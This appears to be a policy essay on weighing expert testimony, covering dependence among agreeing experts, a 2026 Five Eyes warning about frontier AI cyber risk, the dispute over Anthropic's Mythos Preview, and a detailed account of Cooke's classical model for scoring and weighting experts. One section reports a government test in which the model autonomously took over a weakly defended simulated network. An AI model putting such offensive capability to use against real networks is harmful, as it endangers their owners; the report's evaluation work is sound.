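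This cannot happen in the example above, because the official already knows how reliable the first expert is. Suppose instead that the first expert is equally likely to be as good as before or no better than a coin toss, affirming half of true claims and half of false ones. The expert's word now raises the probability that the claim is true from 20 per cent to only about 32 per cent. Suppose also that a follower knows nothing about the claim but can tell good experts from useless ones, and repeats only what the good ones say. If the follower agrees with the first expert, the probability rises to 50 per cent.

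So Coady is right that a follower can add something, even one who would repeat a good expert's mistakes. Goldman's arithmetic also holds. Good experts affirm more truths than falsehoods, so this follower is more likely to agree when the claim is true, which is the condition Goldman set. But someone who already knew the expert was good would give the claim only a 50 per cent chance of being true on the expert's word. Followers who can vouch only for the expert can never raise the official's confidence above that, however many of them there are.

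In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett offers a test that fits both sides, which is that agreement counts for less the more confidently an outsider could have predicted it. If a student in a logic exam always copies the same neighbour, the student's answer adds nothing to the neighbour's. But if the student copied only after judging that the neighbour was good at logic, and might have judged otherwise, the copying is some evidence that the neighbour is good at logic.

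Coady accepts that Goldman's principle points towards an important truth, which he draws from economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people give their opinions in turn. Once the first few have agreed, the next person can reasonably agree too, even if that person's own evidence points the other way. Others never learn of that evidence, so many people may agree on the basis of only two or three independent judgments.

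### The Five Eyes warning

The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On 22 June 2026, the heads of its members' cyber security agencies published a joint statement that AI was "rapidly transforming cyber risk". They wrote that frontier models would change both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Six officials signed the statement, including two from the United States.

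Using the figures from the worked example, six independent judgments would raise a probability of 20 per cent to 99.9 per cent. One judgment and five signatures that repeated it would raise it only to 50 per cent. If each of the other five signatories repeated the first judgment half the time, the probability would be about 88 per cent. An official therefore has to know how the Five Eyes cyber security agencies reached their view, and they published very little about that. They cited no test, data or incident, and CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* noted that they didn't specifically cite classified sources either. In *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), New Zealand's agency announced that its head had "joined" her colleagues, which sounds more like endorsing a text than reaching a separate conclusion. The agencies also describe their partnership as "deep and transparent".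 Sharing threat information is good for security, but it means that several of them may be relying on the same report.

Some of the evidence that governments held in June is public. Britain had AISI's own test of Mythos Preview. The United States had separate evidence, the Amazon report that led to June's export controls on Anthropic, but it is weak evidence of a leap because, according to CyberScoop, older models could already do what it described. The joint statement doesn't show that Australia, Canada or New Zealand had evidence of their own. Based on what is public, an official should treat the warning as something like two judgments and count the other signatures in the way Coady describes. Analysts in Ottawa or Wellington may know very well how careful their British and American colleagues are, and their governments could have declined to sign.

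Everyone who signs a joint text has to accept its wording, and vague wording is easier to accept. The agencies wrote that frontier models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations", without specifying who anticipates this or what would show it to be wrong. They admitted that their recommended actions "are not new". An official could have predicted that security agencies would urge faster patching and stronger login checks, so on Barnett's test their agreement on these measures counts for little.

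The warning also has little bearing on hardened systems. The agencies drew attention to unsupported software, slow patching and needless internet connections, weaknesses that hardening removes. Their statement is better evidence for the claim that ordinary attacks will speed up than for the claim that AI can beat good defences.

News coverage of the warning then made agreement seem wider. CyberScoop and Stanciuc (2026), in *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*, both reported that the agencies expected dangerous models to be "months away" from public availability. That phrase is not in the official text, where the agencies left open exactly what would take months. When two reports share wording that is missing from the original, one has probably followed the other or both have followed a third. The chair of the US House Homeland Security Committee, Andrew Garbarino,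 told CyberScoop that the warning "underscores what the Committee has repeatedly heard" from industry leaders. That may be true, but if the agencies had been listening to the same industry leaders, their warning was not independent support for what the committee had heard.

### One announcement and one test

The first press coverage of Mythos Preview was closer to Goldman's example of the guru. Newport describes how Friedman's column alarmed readers and many major outlets expressed similar unease, with one asking in a headline whether the model was an "AI nightmare waiting to happen". Most reporters couldn't try the model, so they would have written much the same stories whether Anthropic's account was accurate or exaggerated. An official who had read the announcement learned nothing more about the model from articles that repeated it. A reporter could have added evidence by finding a software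 maintainer who had examined one of the flaws.

AISI's evaluation that month was different because its staff ran the model themselves against a simulated company network. The newsletter writer profserious reports in *The 'Mythos Moment'* that the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and that a skilled professional would have needed around 20 hours. AISI depended on Anthropic for access to the model, but Anthropic had no control over the result, and the model could have failed all ten times.

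The evaluation was independent, but it addressed a different claim. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* quotes its limited finding that the model could take over networks that were "small, weakly defended and vulnerable". This supports Anthropic's general account of a highly skilled model, but it doesn't confirm that the model had found thousands of serious flaws.

### What the sceptics shared

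Newport cited several findings against Anthropic's account. The chief executive of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, reported that small, cheap models "recovered much of the same analysis". The security expert Stanislav Fort found that eight existing models could spot the FreeBSD flaw. Schneier concluded that nobody needed Mythos to find such flaws.

The claims by Fort, Schneier and the Hugging Face chief executive all trace back to one company, Aisle. Fort founded it, Schneier cited its test, and a reader commenting on Newport's article pointed out that the chief executive had been quoting the test too. The wording matches Fort's summary in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, which says the small models "recovered much of the same analysis". *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the dispute, lists Schneier, Davi Ottenheimer, Rock Lambros, Gary Marcus and Newport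 among those who cited Aisle's paper.

When so many people rely on one test, any weakness in it affects all their conclusions. Aisle had shown its models where to look, and the reader who corrected Newport quoted Aisle's own report, which called the results an "upper bound" on how well the models would do in a fully autonomous search. The test therefore doesn't show whether the models could have found the flaws on their own, and finding them was much of what Anthropic was claiming.

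The sceptics also had other evidence. Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement … was overblown*, objected that the system under attack had its "sandboxing" turned off, a defence that confines a program so it can't harm the rest of the machine. Newport compared scores on a cybersecurity benchmark, where Mythos Preview got 83.1 per cent and an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, got 66.6. Those figures came from Anthropic, so the case against the company depended partly on what it had chosen to publish. The Decoder counted a second replication attempt besides Aisle's. Like the half-repeaters in the worked example, the sceptics together should therefore count for more than one expert, but for much less than their number suggests.

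Even people who have never read each other's work can make judgements that are not independent. Barnett imagines a woman who tells a chicken's sex from its head movements, and millions of others who tell it from its strut. Both methods are right 90 per cent of the time, and everyone applies them correctly. The woman judges a passing chicken to be female, and the millions judge it to be male. Barnett argues that an onlooker should be undecided, because the millions all used the same method on the same chicken.

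Security professionals routinely distrust company announcements. One reader of Schneier's blog dismissed Anthropic's warning as marketing, comparing it to OpenAI's 2019 claim that its early language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. Newport proposes that people "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone can check them independently. This rule is a reasonable way to avoid being fooled, but people who follow it would have discounted the April announcement whether or not it was true, so even a hundred of them agreeing is no evidence that it was false. For the same reason, officials should discount agreement among agencies that tend to issue warnings.

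### Questions for signatories and witnesses

Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, describes a doctor who gives a second opinion while setting aside the first doctor's diagnosis. She may privately give her colleague's view some weight, but the patient wants to know what she concludes from the symptoms and test results alone. Officials can likewise ask anyone who signs a warning or testifies what they conclude from the evidence itself, setting aside other experts' views. It is best to question people separately, before they have seen one another's answers.

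- **What did you or your staff test or observe yourselves, and whose work did you rely on for the rest?** If several witnesses name the same report, the official should read that report and count it once.
- **If that work turned out to be wrong, what would be left of your case?** Marcus would still have had the point about sandboxing. Someone who had only read about Aisle's test would have had nothing.
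- **What did you say about earlier models?** A witness who has called every new model hype, or every new model an emergency, has given an answer that the official could have predicted.
- **What finding would have stopped you from signing?** For a joint statement, it also helps to ask who objected to the draft and what changed as a result. A signatory who can't think of anything that would have stopped them was probably going to sign anyway.
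- **Why do you trust the people you relied on, and when did you last reject something they told you?** This separates Coady's good judge of forecasters from Goldman's follower of the guru.

Agencies may reply that their evidence is secret, but they can often still tell a cleared official whether it came from the same source as their partners' evidence.

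## How Cooke's classical model scores and weights experts

Hardly anyone in the dispute over AI and hardened systems has a long record of forecasts that an official could check. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, devised a way to create a short one. The experts answer the official's questions along with seed questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. The analyst scores the experts on the seed questions and gives the better scorers more weight on the official's questions. In Research Outreach's *Structured expert judgment using the Classical Method* (2021), Cooke compares this to calibrating a new instrument, such as Galileo's telescope, on known things before using it to study unknown ones.

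Cooke set out the classical model in a 1991 book. Analysts have since used it to study volcanoes, nuclear accidents, food poisoning and sea-level rise. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) lists 45 early panels, including one on information security.

### Three numbers for each question

Experts answer each question with three numbers, called quantiles. Suppose the question is what percentage of a country's hospitals will have installed a security fix after 30 days. An expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 sees a 5 per cent chance that the true figure is below 30, an even chance that it is below 50, and a 95 per cent chance that it is below 70. The three numbers divide the scale into four intervals, to which the expert has in effect assigned probabilities of 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent.

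Experts don't have to know the answer. When a panelist objects "I don't know that", Cooke and Goossens advise the analyst to reply that nobody does, and that a very uncertain expert should choose very wide bounds. The seed questions show whether the width of an expert's ranges matches what they know.

Colson and Cooke (2018) give a simple version of the check in *Expert Elicitation*. An expert who answers ten questions should expect about one true answer to fall outside the range between their 5% and 95% quantiles. If the expert's probabilities are right, three or more will fall outside by chance about 7% of the time, four or more about 1%, and five or more only 0.2%.

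### The calibration score

The full calibration score uses all four intervals, so it also penalizes experts whose medians are consistently too high or too low. Let N be the number of seed questions and s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄) be the shares of true answers that fell in each interval. The expert's predicted shares are p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

To compare the two, the analyst asks how much more probable the results would have been if s, and not p, had been the true probabilities. Each answer in the first interval makes them s₁/p₁ times as probable, each answer in the second makes them s₂/p₂ times as probable, and so on. Multiplying these ratios over all N answers and taking the natural logarithm gives N times this quantity:

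I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

Statisticians call I(s, p) the relative information of s with respect to p. It is zero when s and p match and grows as the difference between them increases. An interval with no answers in it adds nothing to the sum.

Even a perfect expert will seldom match p exactly, so the analyst needs to know how large a mismatch chance could produce. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, 2N × I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. (There are three because the four shares add up to one, so any three fix the fourth.) The calibration score is the probability that a variable with this distribution exceeds the expert's value of 2N × I(s, p). A score near zero means such poor results would be very unlikely if the expert's probabilities were right.

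Suppose two experts, A and B, each answer ten seed questions. One true answer falls below A's 5% quantile, four fall in each of the two middle intervals, and one falls above the 95% quantile. For B, the counts in the same four intervals are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten true answers lie outside the ranges that B was 90% certain would contain them.

| | Predicted share | A's share | A's term in the sum | B's share | B's term in the sum |
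|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.3 | 0.538 |
| 5% to 50% | 0.45 | 0.4 | −0.047 | 0.2 | −0.162 |
| 50% to 95% | 0.45 | 0.4 | −0.047 | 0.2 | −0.162 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.3 | 0.538 |
| I(s, p) | | | 0.044 | | 0.751 |
| 2N × I(s, p) | | | 0.89 | | 15.01 |
| Calibration score | | | 0.83 | | 0.0018 |

Anyone can reproduce the last row in a spreadsheet, where CHISQ.DIST.RT(15.01, 3) gives B's score. A's 0.83 is the highest score possible with ten questions, because the number of answers in each interval must be whole. Twenty is the fewest questions that allow a perfect score of 1.

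Scores like B's are common among real experts. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) recalculated the results of 45 published studies and found that 75 per cent of their 453 experts scored below 0.05.

Excessive caution also lowers the score. An expert whose ranges are wide enough to contain all ten answers, with five on each side of the median, scores 0.55. The same pattern over fifty questions scores about 0.015, because about one answer in ten should fall outside a 90 per cent range.

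### The information score

Two experts can be equally well calibrated even if one gives much narrower, and therefore more useful, ranges. The information score measures how concentrated an expert's answer is compared with a background distribution that spreads probability evenly over every plausible value.

The analyst first fixes the range of plausible values. It runs from the lowest number that any expert gave to the highest, stretched if necessary to include the true answer, plus a margin of usually 10 per cent at each end. For a percentage, the analyst can simply use 0 to 100. Let r₁ to r₄ be the widths of the expert's four intervals as shares of this range. The information score for the question is then:

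0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

This is the same relative information formula, applied to the expert's probabilities and those of the even spread. The expert's overall information score is the average over the seed questions. When the answers to a question span more than about four powers of ten, analysts usually use logarithms of the values.

Suppose A answers the hospital question with 30, 50 and 70. The interval widths are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and the score is 0.55. If B gives a range half as wide, with answers of 40, 50 and 60, the widths are 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and the score is 1.15, about twice A's.

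The information score also depends on how an expert spreads probability within the outer range. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) includes an expert who answers 15, 17 and 75. That range is three times as wide as B's, but the information score is also 1.15 because the expert has put 45 per cent of the probability between 15 and 17.

The true answers affect the information score only by occasionally widening the background range. Experts can therefore raise their scores as much as they like by writing their three numbers close together, so Cooke never uses this score alone.

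### From scores to weights

The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's combined score. Anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets zero weight, and the others get weights in proportion to their combined scores.

If A and B each keep the same interval widths across all ten questions, A's combined score is 0.83 × 0.55, or 0.46, and B's is 0.0018 × 1.15, or 0.002. With no cut-off, A receives 99.5 per cent of the weight, although B's information score is about twice as high.

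To match A, B would need an information score of about 250. Making every range three times narrower adds only about one point, because the score grows with the logarithm of the narrowing, so B would have to repeat this roughly 250 times. Even that wouldn't work, because narrower ranges would miss more of the true answers and lower B's calibration score further. Colson and Cooke report that information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by several powers of ten. In a study of invasive species in the North American Great Lakes, nine experts' calibration scores ranged from 0.45 to about one billionth. Precision therefore matters mainly between experts who are about equally well calibrated.

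After setting the weights, the analyst turns each expert's three numbers into a full probability distribution by spreading the probability evenly within each interval, then takes the weighted average of the distributions. Cooke calls the result the "decision maker", which is confusing because the official makes the decision. Hanea and Nane give an example with three experts, whose ranges for a percentage are 5 to 25, 40 to 60 and 70 to 90, with weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 respectively. The combined distribution gives a 22 per cent chance that the true figure is above 40. With equal weights, the chance would be 65 per cent. An official who would act only if the figure were probably above 40 would therefore act with equal weights but not with the unequal ones.

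The combined distribution has quantiles of its own for every seed question, so the analyst can score it as if it were another expert. The analyst also uses this scoring to set the cut-off, trying each expert's calibration score in turn and keeping the one that gives the combined distribution the highest combined score. In the information-security panel, which had 13 experts and ten seed questions, the weighted combination scored 0.71 for calibration and 1.72 for information. The equally weighted one scored 0.80 and 1.01, so it was slightly better calibrated but much vaguer. This comparison favors the weighted combination, because the analysts chose its weights on the same ten questions, and it doesn't show whether such weights help on new questions.

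Choosing the best cut-off often leaves very few experts with any weight. In 15 of Cooke and Goossens' 45 panels, one person received all of it. An official may find that hard to explain to the other eminent people on the panel. Cooke and Goossens answer that the other experts had usually already supplied the same knowledge, so a weight of zero doesn't mean that an expert contributed nothing. Every expert's numbers also help set the background range. In a study of melting ice sheets that Hanea and Nane re-examine, removing one expert who had zero weight lowered the combination's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3.

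### Why honest answers pay

Cooke designed the weights so that experts do best by stating what they believe. If an expert believes the right range is 30 to 70 but writes 40 to 60 to look decisive, and narrows every other range in the same way, the expert should expect more than 10 per cent of the true answers to fall outside the stated ranges. As the number of questions N grows, the shares s settle at values different from p, so I(s, p) settles above zero. The calibration score depends on 2N × I(s, p), which keeps growing with N, so the score approaches zero and eventually falls below the cut-off.

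An honest expert expects s to approach p, so 2N × I(s, p) stays within the range expected by chance. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, proves that honest answers therefore bring a higher expected weight than dishonest ones when there are enough questions. The proof requires the information score to stay within fixed limits, so that it can't offset a calibration score approaching zero. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "strictly proper", but this rule is only asymptotically so, meaning that the property holds as the number of questions grows.

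Calleo notes that critics of the model deny that the calibration score is a proper scoring rule. Cooke makes a narrower claim, that the complete weight is a proper scoring rule over a long series of questions. He does not guarantee this for any single answer or for a panel with ten seed questions.

The proof also doesn't rule out gaming by experts with a commercial interest. An expert who can tell which questions are seeds could answer those honestly and then exaggerate on the questions that affect policy. Hanea and Nane describe questionnaires that mix the two kinds in random order. They point out that experts will recognise some seeds about the past, but seeds about the near future may be hard to spot. A company's security chief would find it much harder to tell which of thirty forecasts will count towards the score than to recognise a seed about the past.

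### Agreeing on the method first

Cooke asks everyone involved to agree on a method before they know what result it will produce, and to accept that result as the group's view even if they privately disagree with it. He calls this rational consensus, and gives four principles that any such method must satisfy. Accountability means that competent reviewers can see all the data and reproduce the results. Empirical control means testing the experts' estimates against observed facts. Neutrality means that the method encourages experts to state their true opinions and doesn't bias the outcome. Fairness means that nobody prejudges the experts before processing their answers.

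Cooke and Goossens contrast rational consensus with political consensus, in which the organiser gives each interest group the same number of seats and the same weight. A ministry would be using political consensus if it invited two people from AI companies, two from security firms and two well-known sceptics, and weighted them equally. The result would depend on which groups the ministry thought to invite, and any group could dismiss it for that reason. Under rational consensus, someone who rejects the result has to show that the method violated a requirement of scientific procedure.

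The studies don't quite meet the first principle. They publish the experts' names and answers, but not who gave which answer. The organisation that pays for a study can find out, though Cooke and Goossens advise it to consider first whether it really wants to know.

### What a good score leaves out

Calibration is different from closeness to the truth. Cooke and Goossens describe a panel of portfolio managers and risk analysts who estimated office rents in Dutch cities. The equally weighted combination had medians slightly closer to the actual rents than the performance-weighted one, but its calibration score was lower (0.06 compared with 0.33) because only four of the sixteen rents were above its medians. The model does not score distance from the true value because questions use different units, and there is no obvious way to average an error in euros with an error in days.

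The score also doesn't measure the quality of an expert's reasons, or knowledge of anything the seed questions don't cover. The method assumes that performance on the seed questions predicts performance on the questions of interest. According to Colson and Cooke, experts do no better than other people on general-knowledge questions, and their results on them don't predict how well they will do in their own field. Even questions from the right field can be unsuitable. A space-debris panel had to estimate how many tracked particles had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts assumed steady growth, but the real figures varied almost at random, and Cooke and Goossens concluded that the panel had no relevant knowledge to apply. Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions on exactly the same subject whose answers will come out shortly after the experts respond, and regard past data from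 a neighbouring subject as a last resort.

A small number of seed questions makes it hard to tell good experts from mediocre ones. On ten questions, Expert A gets the top score with one true answer below the range and one above. If the same proportions held over a hundred questions, the score would be 0.03. So with only ten questions, an expert whose ranges miss twice as often as they should can still get the top score.

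Luck can also give equally good experts different scores. Hanea and Nane construct two experts who give identical answers to ten questions, except that four of the first expert's medians are exactly right. A true value equal to the median counts as falling in the lower interval, so the first expert's counts for the four intervals become 1, 6, 2 and 1, and the calibration score is 0.39. The second expert scores 0.83. Hanea and Nane caution against concluding that one is much better calibrated, and they suggest treating any score above about 0.05 as good. But the weights use the raw scores, so if the two experts had equal information scores, the first would get about half the weight of the second.

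More seed questions help, though slowly. In Calleo's simulations with 30 independent seeds, experts whose ranges were about a third too narrow scored below 0.05 only 65 per cent of the time. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seeds, but Hanea and Nane argue for at least 15 when there is a full day for the work and no more than 35 questions of interest. A few seeds may still be better than none. When *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to language models answering test questions, the combined answers were right 85.85 per cent of the time with five seeds per subject and 87.42 per cent with fifty.

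The seeds also need to be independent, and often they aren't. If all ten concerned attacks in the same month, a single unexpected campaign could push most of the answers above everyone's medians and make a well-calibrated expert look poorly calibrated. When Calleo simulated perfectly calibrated experts answering strongly related seeds, 14 per cent scored below 0.05 with ten seeds and 68 per cent did with a hundred. More seeds made the problem worse because the formula counts each repetition of a surprise as new evidence against the expert.

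Calleo proposes replacing N in the formula with the number of independent questions the seeds are equivalent to. In three published studies on political violence, terrorism and oil markets, 18 to 21 seeds were equivalent to only about 11 to 13 independent questions. One difficulty with the correction is that a single set of answers can't fully show whether every expert was biased in the same direction or the world had an unusual year. The corrected scores mainly clarify how strong the evidence against a low-scoring expert is, and in the simulations they didn't improve the combined forecasts.

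### Turning a yes/no dispute into quantities

Experts can't give a 5% quantile for a yes-or-no question such as "Does AI threaten hardened systems?" Cooke proposed a version of the model for events that either happen or don't, in which experts assign each event a probability such as 10%, 20% or 30%. One event can't show that a 70% forecast was wrong, so the analyst has to collect many events to which the expert gave 70%, count how many happened, and do the same for the other probabilities. Hanea and Nane say that this version needs many more seed questions, that analysts have seldom used it, and that Excalibur, the standard software for the model, doesn't include it.

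The alternative is to ask about quantities that somebody could measure. For the claim that models can carry an intrusion through a hardened network, experts might estimate what percentage of a thousand attempts on a named test network would end in full control, using the strongest model on sale on a given date. For patching deadlines, they might estimate the median number of hours between the release of a fix and the first working exploit. Uplift could be defined as the ratio between the times similar people take to do the same task with and without the model. Nobody may ever run that last experiment, but Cooke and Goossens regard estimating quantities that could be measured in principle but aren't in practice as the proper use of expert judgement. Their example is the toxicity of a substance to humans.

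Small counts are a poor fit for the model because it works with continuous quantities. AISI made ten attempts with Mythos Preview on its simulated network. An expert who expected about one success in ten could not give a sensible 5% quantile. The only lower count is zero, and an answer of zero would mean a 5% chance of fewer than zero successes, which is impossible. Hours, sums of money and percentages over many attempts avoid this problem.

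Rewriting the question can settle part of the argument before the scoring begins. Two experts who disagree about whether AI "threatens" hardened systems may give nearly the same range for the percentage of successful attempts, in which case they were disagreeing about the word. If their ranges don't overlap, measuring that percentage would show that at least one of them was wrong. The official still has to decide how high the percentage must be to justify restricting a product, because the model doesn't set that threshold.

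### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

A study using the classical model usually begins with a trial run on one or two experts to find badly worded questions. The panel may then meet to discuss the issues and practise giving quantiles. Each expert then answers alone, normally in an interview with the analyst. Cooke and Goossens say a session shouldn't exceed half a day, since people tire after two hours, and that most studies took one to three person-months. A minister with two weeks to decide could use the method only if somebody had already prepared the panel and the questions.

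Other structured methods differ mainly in how much the experts talk to one another. In the Delphi method, an organiser collects estimates and reasons over several rounds and shares them with the whole panel, usually without names, in the hope that the answers will converge. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, relies on a meeting led by a trained facilitator. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) compare it with Cooke's model in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*.

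| Method | Who talks to whom, and when | How the answers become one |
|---|---|---|
| Classical model | Experts may meet beforehand to clarify the questions, then each answers alone | The analyst averages the distributions, weighted by scores on seed questions |
| Delphi | Experts see one another's answers and reasons through the organiser between rounds | The panel converges, or the organiser averages the final round |
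| IDEA | Each expert answers alone, the group discusses the first answers, and each then answers again in private | The analyst averages the second answers, with equal or performance weights |
| SHELF | Each expert answers alone, then the group discusses the answers face to face | The group agrees on one distribution that an impartial observer of the discussion might hold |

Discussion can correct mistakes that no weighting would catch. Someone may have misread a question, or may know of a test that the others have missed. But discussion also makes the final answers less independent, and a forceful speaker can sway the whole group. With SHELF, the official receives a single distribution and may not learn whether six people reached it separately or five deferred to the sixth. IDEA is a compromise, because the analyst has every expert's answer from before the discussion and can see who changed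 their answers afterwards, and by how much.

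## Whether weighting experts by performance improves the answer

An official who pays for seed questions and scoring needs to know whether weighting experts' answers by performance is more accurate than a plain average. Cooke and his collaborators have produced most of the evidence that it is, and other specialists have disputed that evidence since 2008.

### The 45 early panels

Cooke and Goossens scored both kinds of combination in each of their 45 panels, and performance weighting got the higher combined score (calibration multiplied by information) in 44. One of those wins is meaningless because every expert and every combination in that panel, which was on how radioactive material moves through soil, scored about 0.0001 for calibration.

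Performance weighting did better than equal weighting mostly because it gave narrower ranges. Equal weighting was at least as well calibrated in 15 panels, but it failed badly more often, scoring 0.05 or lower for calibration in seven panels, compared with one for performance weighting. In a panel on how radioactive particles settle out of the air, equal weighting scored 0.001 because 13 of the 14 true values were above its medians, and averaging can't remove a mistake that most of the experts share. Performance weighting gave all the weight to one expert in that panel and scored 0.52.

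As in the information-security panel, though, the analysts set the weights and scored the result on the same seed questions, which makes performance weighting look better than it is. If 20 equally good experts answer ten seed questions, a few will do well by luck and receive most of the weight. The weighted combination will then look excellent on those ten questions but have no advantage on an eleventh. Choosing the cut-off on the same questions adds to the problem.

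### Testing the weights on new questions

The best test would use the official's own questions, once the answers were known. According to Colson and Cooke, researchers could do this for only two of the 45 panels. In one of them, on Dutch office rents, the seeds were rent indices for large cities, and a year later the investment firm could compare the experts' forecasts for its own properties with the actual rents. Over both sets of questions, performance weighting scored 0.82 for calibration and equal weighting scored 0.005. That is encouraging, but few officials will find seeds that resemble their real questions as closely as these did.

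For the other panels, researchers use cross-validation. They set the weights using some of the seed questions (the training set) and score the combination on the rest (the test set). With ten seed questions, for example, they can set the weights using eight and test on the other two. There are 45 ways to choose the two, so they repeat this for each pair and average the results.

Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, which were more uniform and better documented than the early panels. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 31 studies when scored on the same seed questions used to set the weights, and in 26 under cross-validation.

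*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) extended the comparison to 49 studies with 516 experts. Under cross-validation, performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting in 42 of the studies, and its combined score was on average 1.63 times as high. If the two methods were equally good and the studies independent, the chance of performance weighting scoring higher in 42 or more would be about one in five million.

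Equal weighting was better calibrated on the test questions, though, with an average score of 0.54 compared with 0.43 for performance weighting. Performance weighting did better overall because its ranges were narrow enough to more than offset that difference. An official who mainly fears being surprised might reasonably prefer the wider ranges from equal weighting.

In the Great Lakes study of invasive species, performance weighting put all the weight on two of the nine experts. Performance weighting and equal weighting gave similar medians for the damage, but the equally weighted ranges were on average 34 per cent wider.

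Performance weighting also helps more when the panel includes a well-calibrated expert. In studies where the best expert scored above 0.5 for calibration, performance weighting's combined score was 2.1 times that of equal weighting. In the other studies, it was only 1.2 times.

### Single-number predictions

The classical model scores ranges, but officials often want a single number. Cooke and colleagues therefore measured how far each combination's median was from the true answer. They report that the medians from performance weighting were 58 per cent closer to the truth than a simple average of the experts' medians. This means the simple average was 1.58 times as far from the truth, so performance weighting reduced the typical error by about 37 per cent.

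Much of that improvement came from a better way of averaging. Averaging the experts' whole probability distributions with equal weights, then taking the median, gives an error about 22 per cent smaller than the simple average does. Performance weighting reduces the remaining error by about 18 per cent. That figure probably overstates the benefit, because the comparison appears to use the same seeds that set the weights.

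Averaging the ends of experts' ranges is a worse mistake and is easy to make in a spreadsheet. Suppose one expert gives a range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, a range both experts consider very unlikely. Colson and Cooke averaged ranges this way in their 33 studies, and the calibration score was below 0.05 in 18 of them.

### The critics and the replies

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how well the method does on questions that weren't used to set the weights. He and others, including Lin and Cheng, tested this by removing one seed question at a time, recalculating the weights, and scoring the weighted combination on the removed question.

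Cooke replied that this test is biased against performance weighting. Suppose that, on ten seed questions, two true answers fall below an expert's stated ranges, three fall in each of the two intervals inside them, and two fall above. If the analyst removes one of the four questions the expert missed, the expert's calibration score on the other nine is 0.27. If the analyst removes one of the other six, it is 0.06. So before the analyst rescales the weights, the expert has about four times as much weight on the questions they missed as on the others. Holding out two questions at a time doesn't fully remove this bias, so the 42 wins in 49 studies may understate the advantage of performance weighting.

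Lin and Cheng's figures are also disputed. *Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2016) compares their scores with those in the database and finds large differences. For the space-debris panel, Lin and Cheng report a combined score of 0.000006 for performance weighting and 0.13 for equal weighting. Cooke and Goossens report 0.25 and 0.14, which reverses the result. For six of the 28 panels, Cooke couldn't tell which study Lin and Cheng meant. He acknowledges that old software and Lin and Cheng's decision to drop some experts and questions may explain part of the difference.

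Cooke's corrections did not all favor performance weighting, although an official might suspect bias because he invented the model. A test by Flandoli and colleagues had put performance weighting slightly ahead of equal weighting in a panel on the volcano Vesuvius, by 0.377 to 0.365. Cooke's corrected calculation put equal weighting well ahead, by 0.380 to 0.231.

Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe raised a more basic objection in 2015. They argued that weighting experts unequally is unlikely to bring significant benefits, because it is so hard to construct a measure of expertise that is both reliable (it gives much the same result when repeated) and valid (it measures what it is meant to).

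Cooke and colleagues tested whether experts really differ by shuffling the answers within each panel, so that each imaginary expert had one real person's answer to the first question, another's to the second, and so on. If the original experts had differed only by luck, the shuffled panels should have scored much like the real ones. The real panel's average calibration score exceeded 95 per cent of the shuffled panels' averages in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected by chance. Some experts were therefore consistently better than others, at least within one set of questions. They may not have known more about the subject, though, because a person who habitually gives sensibly wide ranges will also consistently beat overconfident colleagues.

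The weights can still be unstable. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions, and eight experts received some weight at least once. Seven of those eight received no weight in some sets and all of it in others. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the general method but can't validate a particular set of weights. In *Cooke's Classical Model*, de Nooy (2025) removed experts and seed questions from the same 49 studies and found that combined judgments were more stable in larger panels. With more seed questions, some weighting methods were also more stable, but others showed no clear trend.

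Cooke and Goossens respond to doubts about whether seeds measure the right thing by asking if someone who was overconfident and far from the truth on the seeds should have as much influence as someone who was precise and accurate. Most officials would say no, if the seeds were close to the real questions. If nobody can find such seeds, Cooke and Goossens say the analyst should give up on rational consensus and aim for something more modest, such as a survey of opinion.

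It is harder to say how much performance weighting adds to the cost of a study. Cooke and colleagues argue that writing clear questions takes most of the time in a typical study, and that an official should pay for that work anyway. But they also say agreeing on the seed questions in the ice-sheet study often took longer than writing them. They consider the shortage of qualified analysts an even bigger obstacle.

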